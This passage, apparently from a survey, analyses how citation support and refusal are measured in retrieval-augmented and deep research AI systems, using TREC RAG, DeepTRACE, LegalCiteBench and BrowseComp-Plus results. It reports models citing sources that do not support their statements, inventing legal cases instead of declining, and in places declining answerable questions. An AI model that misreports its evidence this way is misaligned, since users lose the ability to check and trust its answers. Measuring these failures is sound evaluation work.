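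Some uncited sentences may not need a source. The track's sample answer, about how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships, opens with two general, uncited sentences, and TREC's weighted recall counts both as failures. But Xu and colleagues classified only 13% of statements as needing no citation, and GPT-4o left three times that share uncited. A reader who wants to check the answer would need sources for most of those uncited statements.

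Nearly half of the 45 submissions cited a source for every sentence, so their precision and recall were equal. Their scores still ranged from under 0.3 to 0.79. The median recall across all submissions was about 0.45. Neither measure rewards an answer for covering more of the topic, and the winning submission averaged fewer than five sentences per answer.

In 2025, the organisers replaced the short queries with requests several sentences long, such as one about athletes' pay, inclusion, the business of sport, and changes in equipment and training. Answers could have at most 400 words. The assessors graded support for 17 of the 105 requests.

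| Group and submission | Weighted precision | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|
| WING-II, no-llm-refined | 0.844 | 0.844 |
| HLTCOE, cru-ablR | 0.810 | 0.810 |
| ii_research, bm25-rz7b-2025a | 0.779 | 0.764 |
| UTokyo, gpt41 | 0.573 | 0.545 |
| Organisers, rag25_qwen3_20_ag | 0.511 | 0.458 |
| grilllab, grilllab-gpt45-gen | 0.514 | 0.307 |

Of the ten submissions with the highest recall, nine cited a source for every sentence. A few groups, such as grilllab, still lost a lot of recall by leaving sentences uncited. Grilllab's submission cited sources for about 60% of its sentences. For most groups, inaccurate citations were the larger problem. Median recall was about 0.40, and the weakest submissions scored below 0.10, which means that the first passage they cited almost never supported the sentence. The median was slightly lower than in 2024, but the requests were harder and the topics different,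 so comparing the two years doesn't show whether systems got better or worse.

### Auditing deep research agents

Deep research agents search the web many times for a single request and write a report that can contain dozens of statements. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited commercial agents and ordinary AI search engines in August 2025 using 303 questions. Of these, 168 were on debated topics and 135 came from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine.

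For each report, a language model fills in a grid with a row for every statement and a column for every source the report lists, marking each cell where the source supports the statement. A second grid marks which sources each statement cites. *Citation accuracy* is the share of citations in which the source supports the statement, so it resembles citation precision. *Citation thoroughness* is the share of supporting statement-source pairs that the report cites. If five of the listed sources support a statement and the report cites one of them, thoroughness for that statement is 20%, although one citation may be enough for a reader. A statement counts as unsupported only if none of the listed sources supports it, including those it doesn't cite, which is a more lenient test than citation recall.

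| System | Unsupported statements (%) | Citation accuracy (%) | Citation thoroughness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 12.5 | 79.1 | 87.5 |
| YouChat Deep Research | 74.6 | 72.3 | 83.5 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 53.6 | 50.3 | 27.1 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2 | 62.1 | 13.2 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 97.5 | 58.0 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5 with web search | 58.9 | 31.4 | 17.9 |

GPT-5 Deep Research did far better than the rest, and better than GPT-5 with ordinary web search. But about a fifth of its citations didn't support the statements they were attached to, and it presented only one side on 54.7% of the debate questions.

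The most alarming figures in the table are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's reports averaged 30 statements with 0.2 citations each, or about six citations per report, of which 58% (three or four) were accurate. But the audit classed only 22.5% of the statements as relevant to the question, about seven per report, and found support for 2.5% of those, or less than one statement in five reports. Nearly all the accurate citations must therefore belong to statements the audit set aside as irrelevant, a category meant for greetings and other filler. The language model may have sorted the statements badly, in which case the 97.5% rate of unsupported statements is much too high. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another. GPT-5 Deep Research's lead is too large for such errors to erase, but the exact percentages for the other systems are not very reliable.

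Other benchmarks give higher figures for citation accuracy. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* summarises two of them. On DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 PhD-level research tasks, accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, a set of 100 tasks from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The two benchmarks measure different things on different questions, so their scores can't be compared.

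Revision can damage a well-cited report. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) tested what happens when a user asks an agent to revise its report. Revised reports from OpenAI's agent had on average 7.0 fewer supported claims and 11.2 fewer citations. Another agent, LC ODR, made noticeably more claims when asked to reflect on its draft, but the number of supported claims did not increase as much. An audit of first drafts therefore overstates the quality of reports after a few rounds of editing.

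Partial support matters a great deal in specialist work. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) gave three open-weight models unsolved biomedical research questions and checked 4,649 citations that pointed to real papers or trial records.

| Model | Citations | Support (%) | Partial support (%) | Wrong paper (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2 | 45.8 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8 | 49.9 | 20.2 |
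| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1 | 39.2 | 56.7 |
| All | 4,649 | 37.4 | 46.7 | 15.9 |

Under a strict yes/no rule, 37% of these citations pass. With half credit for partial support, as at TREC, the score is 61%. Almost half of the citations give only partial support, so the choice of rule matters more here than the difference between the two better models. The choice of judge matters too, since the share of wrong papers was 10.6% with a second language model as judge, instead of 15.9%. Wrong papers were no more common in answers that were otherwise poorly grounded, so a reader can't detect them from the quality of the surrounding text.

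*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link each key claim to the specific evidence for it, because checking reports is becoming harder than producing them. A log of an agent's searches isn't enough, since it doesn't show which finding supports which claim.

Developers also can't tell what to fix from a low score for a whole report. An unsupported sentence may be made up, or it may be correct but missing its citation. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced such errors through the top three systems on DeepResearch Bench's open-source leaderboard in May 2026. In each system, a "searcher" condenses web pages, a "researcher" writes notes with citations, and an "orchestrator" assembles the report. MS-Agent, one of the three systems, also has a "reporter" that writes the chapters.

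The method compares each agent's sentences with the input that agent received, not with the original web pages. A language model first looks for text in the input that supports the sentence. If the input doesn't fully support it, the sentence counts as a hallucination. If the supporting text had no citations, the agent relied on uncited material. If it had citations, the agent either dropped them all, kept too few, or made no mistake. On a sample of 50 sentences, the method agreed with human annotators 76% of the time.

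The table shows the share of sampled sentences with a mistake, based on 20 research tasks and 110 to 200 sentences per cell.

| Agent | AI-Q (%) | MS-Agent (%) | TrajectoryKit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, copied extracts | 3.8 | 6.4 | none |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0 | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| Researcher | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Reporter | none | 61.6 | none |
| Orchestrator | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

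Agents that condense one document at a time rarely make errors. AI-Q's searcher, which writes a single summary of all the pages a query returns, has an error rate of 62%. TrajectoryKit runs entirely on a small open-weight model, and its orchestrator made errors in 92.5% of its sentences.

AI-Q's researcher makes mistakes more than twice as often as its orchestrator, but 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports began with the orchestrator. Much of what the researcher writes never reaches the report, so many of its mistakes don't either. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations. The rest were citation mistakes, in which the orchestrator's input supported a statement but the orchestrator didn't cite it properly. These figures imply that such citation mistakes made up about 58% of all errors in the final reports.

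That kind of error is comparatively easy to fix. Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator not to use uncited information, and separately replaced the researcher's notes with raw extracts from the sources. These changes raised citation recall by 5% and citation precision by 3 to 7 points, without making the reports worse in other respects.

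## When the corpus holds little or no evidence

If the corpus contains no supporting passage for a system to cite, every answer fails, no matter how well the system searches and writes. A low score can therefore mean either that the system cites badly or that evaluators asked questions that can't be answered from the corpus.

### Three factors in one score

The score that Bohnet and colleagues use, the share of all test questions with a passing pair, is the product of three other shares:

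score = *A* × *F* × *P*

*A* is the share of questions for which the corpus holds support. *F* is the share of those questions for which the system finds the support. Among the questions where the system finds support, *P* is the share for which the returned pair passes.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, the corpus holds evidence for 700, the system finds it for 560, and 476 pairs pass. The score is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.85, or 47.6%. Of the 524 failures, 300 had no evidence in the corpus, 140 had evidence that the system missed, and 84 had evidence that the system found but used badly.

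No system could exceed 70% on this test. Perfect search would raise this system's score to 59.5%, and perfect use of the evidence it finds would raise it to 56%. Adding documents for the 300 questions the corpus doesn't cover would raise it to 68% if *F* and *P* stayed the same, so expanding the corpus would help most here.

The split is an analytic device that published scores don't include. Measuring *A* would require searching the whole corpus for each question, and failing to find a passage doesn't prove that none exists. *Re:CAP* (2026), which deals with companies' internal assistants, points out that large indexes contain 100 million passages or more and change continuously. Operators usually have no labels showing which passages are relevant to a query, so they can't tell a failed search from a model that misread good evidence. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness,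 and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) argues for reporting these two failures separately because they need different repairs. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) traced one system's errors to their causes. Retrieval failures were the largest group, at 32.5% of errors, and the main reason for them was that the corpus lacked the information.

Existing scores can put a lower limit on *A*. The best retrieve-then-read version in the 2022 benchmark passed on 71.4% of the questions, so Wikipedia supports an answer to at least about that many. The true share is probably much higher, because the benchmark used only questions for which annotators had already found a short answer in Wikipedia. For the same reason, the benchmark hardly tested what systems do without evidence.

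### True answers without a source

A 2023 study includes a Bengali question that asks for the mother tongue of the Marma people. The system answered "Burmese", which matches the answer key, but the answer fails the attribution test because the retrieved passage describes the Burmese language without mentioning the Marma. With that passage, a wrong answer such as "Portuguese" would also have failed, as would "I don't know".

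In the invented test, a system that knows the answers to 250 of the 300 unsupported questions scores zero on them, the same as a system that makes up all 300 answers. This is reasonable for a reader who has only the citation to go on and so can't tell the two systems apart. But the score hides a difference that matters to anyone choosing between them.

In *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026), researchers deleted the supporting passages for 400 questions from each of three datasets, then counted refusals, wrong answers, and correct answers given despite the missing evidence. An agent with a standard mix of search methods refused 76.7% of the questions on average and answered 12.8% wrongly. It answered the remaining 10.5% or so correctly, which is almost half of the questions it attempted.

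A second agent, which searched for passages containing particular words, refused 82.8% and was wrong on 8.3%. The paper's explanation is that a search for exact words returns nothing when the evidence is missing, while a search by meaning nearly always returns something related.

### Negative, comparative and very recent claims

Some claims rarely have a single source, even in a huge corpus. Menick and colleagues, who built GopherCite, give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher". The claim follows from the presidents' biographies, but probably nobody has written it down, so a system would have to quote the occupations of every president. Statistical claims are harder still. Someone would have to count articles to support the claim that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain the word "foam".

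It is also hard to find sources that deny things nobody believes. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan, which raters accepted as support. There is almost nothing to quote for the true answer, because people don't write articles denying that an energy drink makes wings grow. GopherCite correctly answered a question about whether humans use only 10% of their brains, a claim that people do write articles to deny. Menick and colleagues suggest that an opponent could search for evidence against a negative claim, and the claim would stand if the opponent found none. The reliability of this test would depend on how well the opponent searches.

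Comparisons usually need at least two passages. "Which band has more members, Chvrches or Goodbye Mr. Mackenzie?" is easy to answer from the two bands' pages, but Bohnet and colleagues' systems could return only one paragraph. An answer citing both pages would count as supported under ALCE's citation recall. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), which describes an evaluation of cited reports, counts a sentence as supported only if each of its citations supports it independently, so the same answer would fail.

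A fixed corpus lacks anything that happened after its date. The 2022 benchmark's copy of Wikipedia dates from October 2021, so it can't support a true answer about the 2022 World Cup. Worse, it can support an outdated one. If a user asks in 2023 who won the last World Cup, a rater who goes only by the text may accept a paragraph on France's 2018 victory as support for the answer "France". GopherCite used live Google results partly to handle such questions, but the available evidence then changes from one test to the next, and so does *A*.

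### Declining to answer

When a system finds no support for an answer, the honest response is to decline. Bohnet and colleagues' formula gives no credit for this, because it divides by the total number of questions and counts a refusal as a failure. Since a guess sometimes passes, a developer who optimises this score will build a system that always guesses.

Dividing by the number of questions answered has the opposite effect. If the system in the invented test declined the 440 questions for which it found no evidence, its score would rise from 47.6% to 476/560, or 85%, though it would give the same good answers. It could score even higher by answering only the ten questions it was surest of.

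GopherCite shows the practical downside of declining to answer. For each question, it wrote many candidate answers with quotations, and a smaller model trained on raters' preferences scored them. If the best score fell below a threshold, the system replied "I don't know", so raising the threshold made it decline more often. The table shows approximate results per 100 questions, counting an answer as good if raters found it both plausible and supported.

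| Questions | Policy | Good answers | Bad answers | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answer all | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Natural Questions | Answer 70% | 63 | 7 | 30 |
| ELI5 | Answer all | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| ELI5 | Answer 70% | 56 | 14 | 30 |

Quality on Natural Questions, measured over the answered questions, rises from 80% to 90%. But the system gives up 17 good answers to avoid 13 bad ones, which is worthwhile only if a bad answer does at least 1.3 times as much harm as a good one does good. The trade-off is much better on ELI5, where the system gives up 11 good answers to avoid 19 bad ones.

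The experiment tests whether the system can identify its own weak answers, not whether it can detect missing evidence. Menick and colleagues kept only Natural Questions items for which annotators had marked both a short answer and a supporting passage, and only ELI5 items whose top Reddit answer contained a link. They acknowledge that the ELI5 filter made supported answers more likely.

Questions can also be excluded from the score because of the raters, as 192 of GopherCite's 307 Natural Questions items were. Bohnet and colleagues complained that this makes GopherCite's 80% score hard to interpret. The system gave about 92 good answers to the remaining 115 questions, so its score on all 307 could be anywhere from 30%, if every excluded answer was bad, to 93%, if every one was good.

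Raters could skip items, and Menick and colleagues kept only questions for which every system in the comparison had a rating, so one unrated answer removed the question for all of them. This makes the comparison between the systems fair. But if raters tended to skip difficult topics, the remaining questions were easier than the original set, and every system's score is too high.

### Giving credit for justified refusals

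The simplest fix is to count a refusal as correct when there is no evidence. *BERAG* (2026), which tests questions about images, uses a rule called "Strict RAG". To be scored correct, a system must decline when the document with the answer is missing from the retrieved set and answer correctly when it is there. The next table applies the three scoring methods to the invented test.

| Policy | All questions (%) | Answered questions (%) | Strict RAG (%) |
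|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 47.6 | 47.6 | 47.6 |
| Declines when it found no evidence | 47.6 | 85.0 | 91.6 |
| Declines everything | 0 | undefined | 44.0 |

Strict RAG clearly rewards the sensible policy. But a system that declines every question gets 44%, almost as much as one that answers 476 questions well. The score for declining everything is always one minus the share of questions with successful retrieval, so a worse search engine raises it. The rule also credits refusals on the 140 questions where the corpus held evidence that the search missed. That is a fair way to judge the language model, which never received the evidence, but it is unfair to a user who wants an answer.

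Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, separate refusals from answers and citations. Their Trust-Score is the average of three F1 scores:

Trust-Score = (refusal F1 + answer F1 + citation F1) / 3

Citation F1 combines ALCE's citation recall and precision. To score answers, Song and colleagues count only the claims in the answer key that the retrieved passages support. Suppose the key lists four claims, the passages support two, and a system gives those two plus one from memory. Its ordinary recall is 3/4, while a system that sticks to its passages can get at most 2/4, by giving both supported claims. Song and colleagues' method scores both answers 2/2.

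They then average these results twice, once over the questions the system answered and once over the answerable questions. Suppose 60 of 100 questions are answerable, and a system answers 40 questions, of which 30 are answerable, and gets those 30 completely right. The two averages are 30/40 and 30/60, which give an F1 of 0.60. Answering without evidence lowers the first average and refusing answerable questions lowers the second, so a system can't improve its score just by doing more of either.

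Refusal F1 averages two scores, one for identifying the questions to decline and one for identifying those to answer. The table compares two trivial policies with a version of Llama-3-8B that Song and colleagues trained on examples that included refusals. Each question came with five retrieved passages.

| Dataset | Answerable | Unanswerable | Always answer | Always refuse | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
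| ASQA | 610 | 338 | 39.2 | 26.3 | 65.5 |
| QAMPARI | 295 | 705 | 22.8 | 41.3 | 70.7 |
| ELI5 | 207 | 793 | 17.1 | 44.2 | 63.6 |

Some real systems followed these policies. Llama-2-7B, prompted with examples, refused every question on ASQA and QAMPARI, and a version trained to give better citations answered every question on all three datasets. The mix of questions alone can change a fixed policy's refusal F1 by up to 22 points, so the scores are comparable only between systems tested on the same questions and passages.

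Song and colleagues count a question as answerable if the passages support at least one claim in the answer key. This definition requires an answer key, which attributed question answering did without. If the passages support a valid answer that the key omits, a system that gives that answer and cites its source is wrong by their standard.

### Sufficient context

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define answerability without an answer key in *Sufficient Context*. The retrieved text is sufficient if the question has a plausible answer given the information in that text. AIS tests whether a source supports a particular answer, while this definition only requires that a plausible answer exists. That answer may be false, as long as the text supports it.

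Sufficient text must also settle ambiguities. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't enough, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes the text sufficient. Given this definition and one example, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases.

Joren and colleagues then tested how models behave with and without enough text to answer a question. On MuSiQue, whose questions need several documents, the text was insufficient for 55.4% of the questions. Models often answered these questions wrongly instead of declining, and they declined less often when given any text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%.

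Models also answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the text was insufficient. Some of these answers came from memory, and others from lucky guesses on yes/no or two-option questions. In one case, the text listed the actresses in a film but not their earlier television roles, and the model had to supply the missing fact itself.

Joren and colleagues count correct answers as successes even when the retrieved text is insufficient, so they reject the rule of always declining in such cases. They combine the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its confidence, and decline when the combined score is low. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2 to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. In attributed question answering, most of the correct answers given despite insufficient text would still fail, because the text doesn't support them. Which policy is better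 depends on whether users want an answer that is probably correct or one they can check.

### Refusal tests since 2025

Newer benchmarks score answerable and unanswerable questions separately, because a combined score can hide poor results on one kind. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) pairs questions that have no answer with similar ones that do. Some of the unanswerable questions ask about things nobody knows ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some rest on a false assumption ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and some leave out necessary details ("What is the capital of Georgia?").

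Across nine models, Wikipedia search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered the average rate of correct refusals from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that decline came from one weak model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average, and Kimi-K2 improved slightly. The clearer finding is that all nine models were bad at noticing missing details, with or without search, and handled only about a quarter of such questions correctly.

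Xie and colleagues also found that models decline more reliably when the search results contain direct evidence that a question has no answer. A model can then cite that evidence when it declines. *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (2024) introduced ARGUE, a framework for scoring long reports in which assessors write the questions that a good report should answer. According to *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025), the framework also covers sentences that correctly tell the reader that the collection can't answer one of these questions.

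Commercial systems differ widely in how often they answer questions their knowledge bases don't cover. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) ran 54 trials with such questions. Gemini answered 53 of them, OpenAI's retrieval system 12, and CustomGPT.ai, a commercial chatbot builder, 9. CustomGPT.ai also declined 289 times on other questions, and in 258 of those cases its search had returned nothing. The remaining wrong answers, about 2% for each system, mostly came with retrieved passages attached. A system can tell that it should decline much more easily when its search returns nothing than when it returns a related but inadequate passage.

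The newest tests make missing evidence harder to spot. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) places an unanswerable question within a chain of steps, so an agent has to complete several searches before it reaches the point where no answer exists. *RefusalBench* (2025) includes a set built from 100 questions, each with ten passages, up to five of which are relevant. Leading models answer the original questions perfectly, so the difficulty of those questions can't explain a failure to refuse properly. According to *MARO* (2026), *RefusalBench* found that models are often either overconfident or overcautious. *MARO*, which compares system designs, has a separate category for replies that decline and then answer anyway. A scorer that looks only for "I don't know" would count such a reply as a refusal, although the user has received an unsupported answer.

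### Languages with less text

Gaps are more common in languages with less written material. A system can try to fill them by searching in other languages. CORA, for example, searches Wikipedia in all languages and uses the best 5 to 10 passages to write a short answer in the language of the question. In *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (Muller, Wieting and colleagues, 2023), three speakers of each language judged whether CORA's passages supported its answers, with machine translation where necessary.

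| Language | Supported by top passage (%) | Supported by any passage (%) | Correct answers with support (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 27.9 | 45.6 | 67.3 |
| Finnish | 38.7 | 50.9 | 80.4 |
| Japanese | 11.8 | 37.3 | 53.1 |
| Russian | 27.5 | 40.9 | 67.5 |
| Telugu | 23.3 | 31.7 | 93.1 |

In Japanese, 47% of CORA's correct answers, meaning those that exactly matched the answer key, had no support in any passage it had used. The abstract of Muller and colleagues' conference version gives a maximum of 50%. The Marma answer is one example of an unsupported correct answer. Others were yes/no answers that looked like guesses, and guesses would match the key about half the time.

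A small corpus can't be the whole explanation. Telugu has a far smaller Wikipedia than Japanese and the lowest overall rate of support, but nearly all of its correct answers had a source. The raters also saw only the passages that CORA supplied, so their verdicts don't show whether Wikipedia lacked the evidence or the search missed it.

Searching in English helped surprisingly little. Only 0.3% of answers in Telugu and 4.0% in Finnish were supported by an English passage but by none in the question's own language. Muller and colleagues conclude that retrieval across languages needs to improve. This seems likely, since English Wikipedia must cover more than a few per cent of the missing facts, though many questions about local matters may have no English source.

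The rater's background can also affect whether a passage is judged to support an answer. For a question about how many "countries" there are in the United States, with the answer 50, English-speaking raters accepted a passage describing 50 states as support, while Telugu speakers rejected the translated version. Muller and colleagues suspect that the English speakers read the question more loosely because they were familiar with the United States. Overall, judgements made in English differed from those made in the original language for 4% to 11% of the items.

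### Asking for authorities with no text to search

In the extreme case, a system has no corpus. Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, asked 21 language models for legal precedents without letting them search. They built about 24,000 test items from 1,000 US court opinions. In one of the hardest tasks, a model reads a legal question taken from an opinion and must list the cases that the court cited, with the exact volume and page numbers. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100, and a model trained specially on legal text scored lower.

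The models seldom admitted that they didn't know. Chen and colleagues measure this with a Misleading Answer Rate:

rate = low-scoring replies that name a specific case or citation / all low-scoring replies

Among low-scoring replies, which get 40 points or less out of 100, the share that gave a wrong answer instead of declining was above 94% for 20 of the 21 models and 89% for GPT-5-mini. Because this rate covers only failures, it doesn't show how often a model misleads people. A model that fails on 10 of 100 questions and names a wrong case each time has a rate of 100%. One that fails on 90 and declines half of those has a rate of 50%, although it gives 45 misleading answers instead of 10. This matters little for listing a court's citations, where nearly every reply failed, but it would matter for systems that fail less often.

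Two features of the test probably push the rate up. The instructions told models to act as legal research experts and list the relevant cases directly, which discourages refusals. The answer key contains only the cases the court cited, so a real and relevant case that the court did not cite counts as a wrong answer.

Chen and colleagues then told three smaller models not to guess if they were uncertain about a citation. The misleading rate fell from 100% to 62.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 89.8% to 69.9% for Qwen3-14B, but only from 100% to 98.3% for Mistral-7B. The instruction made two of the models more willing to decline, but it didn't give them the case law they were missing, and the share of correct citations stayed near zero for all three.

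## When the evidence exists but is hard to locate

An answer can fail even though the corpus contains a passage that supports it. The system may not retrieve that passage, or may retrieve it but cite a different one. Evaluators can also overlook good evidence if they check citations against a short list of approved passages or read only one of a sentence's citations.

### Finding a passage and pointing to it

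Bohnet and colleagues tested twelve versions of their retrieve-then-read system, five of which are in the table. BM25 searches by shared words, while GTR compares vectors.

| Retriever | Paragraphs the reader sees | Paragraph the system cites | Exact match (%) | Human AIS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1 | the same one | 20.2 | 26.0 |
| BM25 | 50 | highest-ranked one containing the answer | 45.6 | 48.5 |
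| GTR | 1 | the same one | 41.1 | 65.5 |
| GTR | 50 | highest-ranked one | 53.3 | 51.0 |
| GTR | 50 | highest-ranked one containing the answer | 53.3 | 63.3 |

The best GTR version beat the best BM25 version by 17 points of human AIS, but the readers in those two versions also received different numbers of paragraphs. GTR led by 15 points when both readers got 50 paragraphs and by almost 40 when both got one. When the reader gets only one paragraph, the search has to rank good evidence first, rather than just include it somewhere in the top 50.

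The last two versions gave the same answers and differed only in how they chose a citation. One always cited the highest-ranked paragraph. The other cited the highest-ranked paragraph that contained the answer's exact words, and scored 12 points higher. So about 120 in every 1,000 answers failed in the first of these versions only because it cited the wrong paragraph.

Choosing the paragraph with an entailment model worked better than looking for the answer's words, and gave the 71.4% mentioned earlier. Exact match was again 53.3%, which suggests that the answers were the same, although the paper describes the reader as writing from the chosen paragraph. If the answers were the same, one set of them scored 51%, 63% or 71% depending on which paragraph was cited. Post-hoc retrieval gained much less from the same change, rising from 55.6% to 59.0%, probably because fewer of PaLM's answers had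 any supporting paragraph among the 50.

### What five passages can cover

In most of Gao and colleagues' tests on the ALCE benchmark, the model read only the top five passages. On ASQA, the set of ambiguous questions, those passages contained 56.8% of the short answers in the answer key, which is the most a model could cover using only what it read. ChatGPT's answers covered 40.4%, so it left out at least 29% of the answers in those passages.

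The citation scores don't measure this ceiling. One ASQA question asks when the US broke away from England, and the reference answer gives the declaration of independence in 1776 and the Treaty of Paris in 1783. If the search finds only passages about 1776, a system can write one well-cited sentence about the declaration and get perfect citation recall and precision.

Gao and colleagues tried two ways around the limit. They replaced each passage with a summary, on average a sixth as long, so that ten would fit. Coverage rose to 43.3%, but citation recall fell from 73.6% to 68.9% because summaries drop details. They also let ChatGPT search again among the top 100 passages while it wrote, but coverage fell to 32.4% and citation recall to 58.3%. ChatGPT had difficulty writing a detailed query before it had seen any passages.

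Even when the researchers picked five passages that together covered as much as the top 100, ChatGPT's answers fell well short of what those passages contained.

### Evidence spread over several documents

Evidence is harder to find when it is spread across several documents, because each document may resemble the question only slightly. *AuthTrace* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on 860 essays and other prose pieces by five modern Chinese writers, including Lu Xun. Each writer returned to the same themes in the same style, so a search turns up many passages that seem relevant but don't support the answer. *AuthTrace* groups its 2,099 questions by the number of documents their quoted evidence comes from.

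Each system has two scores. Evidence recall is the share of the quoted evidence that the system's retrieved text covers. Correctness is a language model's grade for the answer, from 0 to 3, converted to a percentage. Each cell lists evidence recall first, then correctness.

| System | 1 document | 2 documents | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the evidence | 100 / 81.6 | 100 / 71.1 | 100 / 69.8 |
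| Ordinary passage search | 91.0 / 72.8 | 54.9 / 43.0 | 31.9 / 32.7 |
| HippoRAG2 (follows a graph of linked facts) | 95.1 / 78.6 | 83.0 / 58.9 | 65.4 / 44.1 |
| LLM-Wiki (sorts the texts by theme beforehand) | 95.1 / 73.0 | 82.0 / 60.9 | 67.8 / 52.1 |

Ordinary search handles single-document questions well, but its correctness drops by 40 points between the first column and the last. A model given all the evidence drops by only 12 points, so most of the decline comes from missing evidence rather than the difficulty of combining it. Among ordinary search answers that scored below a third, 86% had less than half of the evidence they needed.

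Retrieving more passages can help even when a larger share of them is irrelevant. When Wu and colleagues raised the number of passages from 5 to 15, the share of useful ones fell from 20.8% to 9.9%, but evidence recall rose from 67.2% to 76.7% and correctness from 54.8 to 61.4. Irrelevant text did more harm with a different reader model, GPT-4.1-mini. On questions needing three or more documents, HippoRAG2 and LLM-Wiki each retrieved about 70% of the evidence, but the model's answers scored 56.7 with HippoRAG2's text and 68.1 with LLM-Wiki's, which contained much less irrelevant material.

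The paper reports a correlation of 0.96 between evidence recall and correctness. Some of that comes from mixing easy and hard questions, since needing more documents lowers both scores. The evidence labels may also be incomplete, because language models wrote the multi-document questions from groups of texts on one theme, and only quotations from those texts count. In a human check of 200 questions, 97% were valid. The check covered whether the quoted evidence supported the answer, but not whether another essay would have served equally well, which is quite possible when writers repeat themselves.

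### Hard web searches with known evidence

The evidence for a difficult web question is usually unknown, so nobody can tell whether an agent that fails searched badly or reasoned badly. BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 deliberately obscure questions from OpenAI, has this problem because it supplies only questions and answers. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma et al., 2025) rebuilds it with a fixed corpus. OpenAI's o3 model searched for web pages that supported each clue in a question, and 14 students spent over 400 hours checking the pages and looking for replacements for inadequate ones. This left 830 questions with an average of 6.1 evidence documents each. The researchers then added distractor pages that Google returned for related searches, which brought the corpus to 100,195 documents.

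The table shows some of the agents, each of which could search any number of times. "Retrieved" is the share of the listed evidence documents that turned up in at least one of the agent's searches. Qwen is a retriever that compares vectors. Citation precision here is the share of cited documents that are on the list, and citation recall is the share of listed documents that the answer cites.

| Agent and retriever | Correct answers (%) | Retrieved (%) | Citation precision (%) | Citation recall (%) |
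|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Qwen | 70.1 | 79.0 | 83.4 | 62.3 |
| GPT-5, BM25 | 55.9 | 61.7 | 71.8 | 51.3 |
| o3, Qwen | 63.5 | 73.2 | 91.8 | 56.2 |
| Claude Opus 4, Qwen | 36.1 | 50.8 | 58.9 | 42.6 |
| GPT-4.1, Qwen | 35.4 | 36.9 | 58.5 | 28.2 |
| GPT-4.1, BM25 | 14.6 | 16.4 | 37.0 | 16.1 |

GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when it received all the evidence documents, so when it had to search for them, nearly all its errors came from not finding them. A single search with the whole question as the query found few of these documents. The Qwen retriever's top five results contained 14.5% of them, and BM25's contained 1.2%. GPT-5 did much better by searching more than 20 times per question.

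GPT-5 with Qwen retrieved 79% of the listed documents but cited only 62%, which may be partly because it didn't need to cite them all. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) notes that the corpus repeats each answer in several documents, typically two and at most ten, and that any one of them is enough. *AtlasNav* (2026) describes an agent that reached only some of the listed documents for a question about a rugby player but still found every fact that mattered. o3's very high precision may also be partly due to the fact that o3 proposed the pages on the list.

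*FineVerify* (2026) found errors in 10 of 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions, including several with more than one valid answer. It also describes a case where the evidence exists but a web address alone doesn't lead to it. The correct answer was Finland, and the evidence was on an OECD page about mammography machines. The 2023 figures appeared only after a visitor clicked on the page, which didn't change the address. An automatic checker that loaded the address reported finding no evidence.

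A corpus of 100,000 documents is tiny compared with the web. Chen and colleagues added general web pages to reach 9.8 million documents, almost a hundred times the original number (the paper says ten times). The share of evidence documents in the Qwen retriever's top 1,000 then fell from 76.7% to 64.2%. The new pages all counted as irrelevant because nobody had judged them, though some may have contained good evidence. But the accuracy of one weak agent, Qwen3-32B, also fell, from 10.4% to 7.1%, so useful documents had probably become harder to find. *CORE* (2026) tests agents on 553 million documents collected from the web independently of the questions. It includes only questions with verified evidence for every step of the reasoning.

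### Evidence buried in long texts

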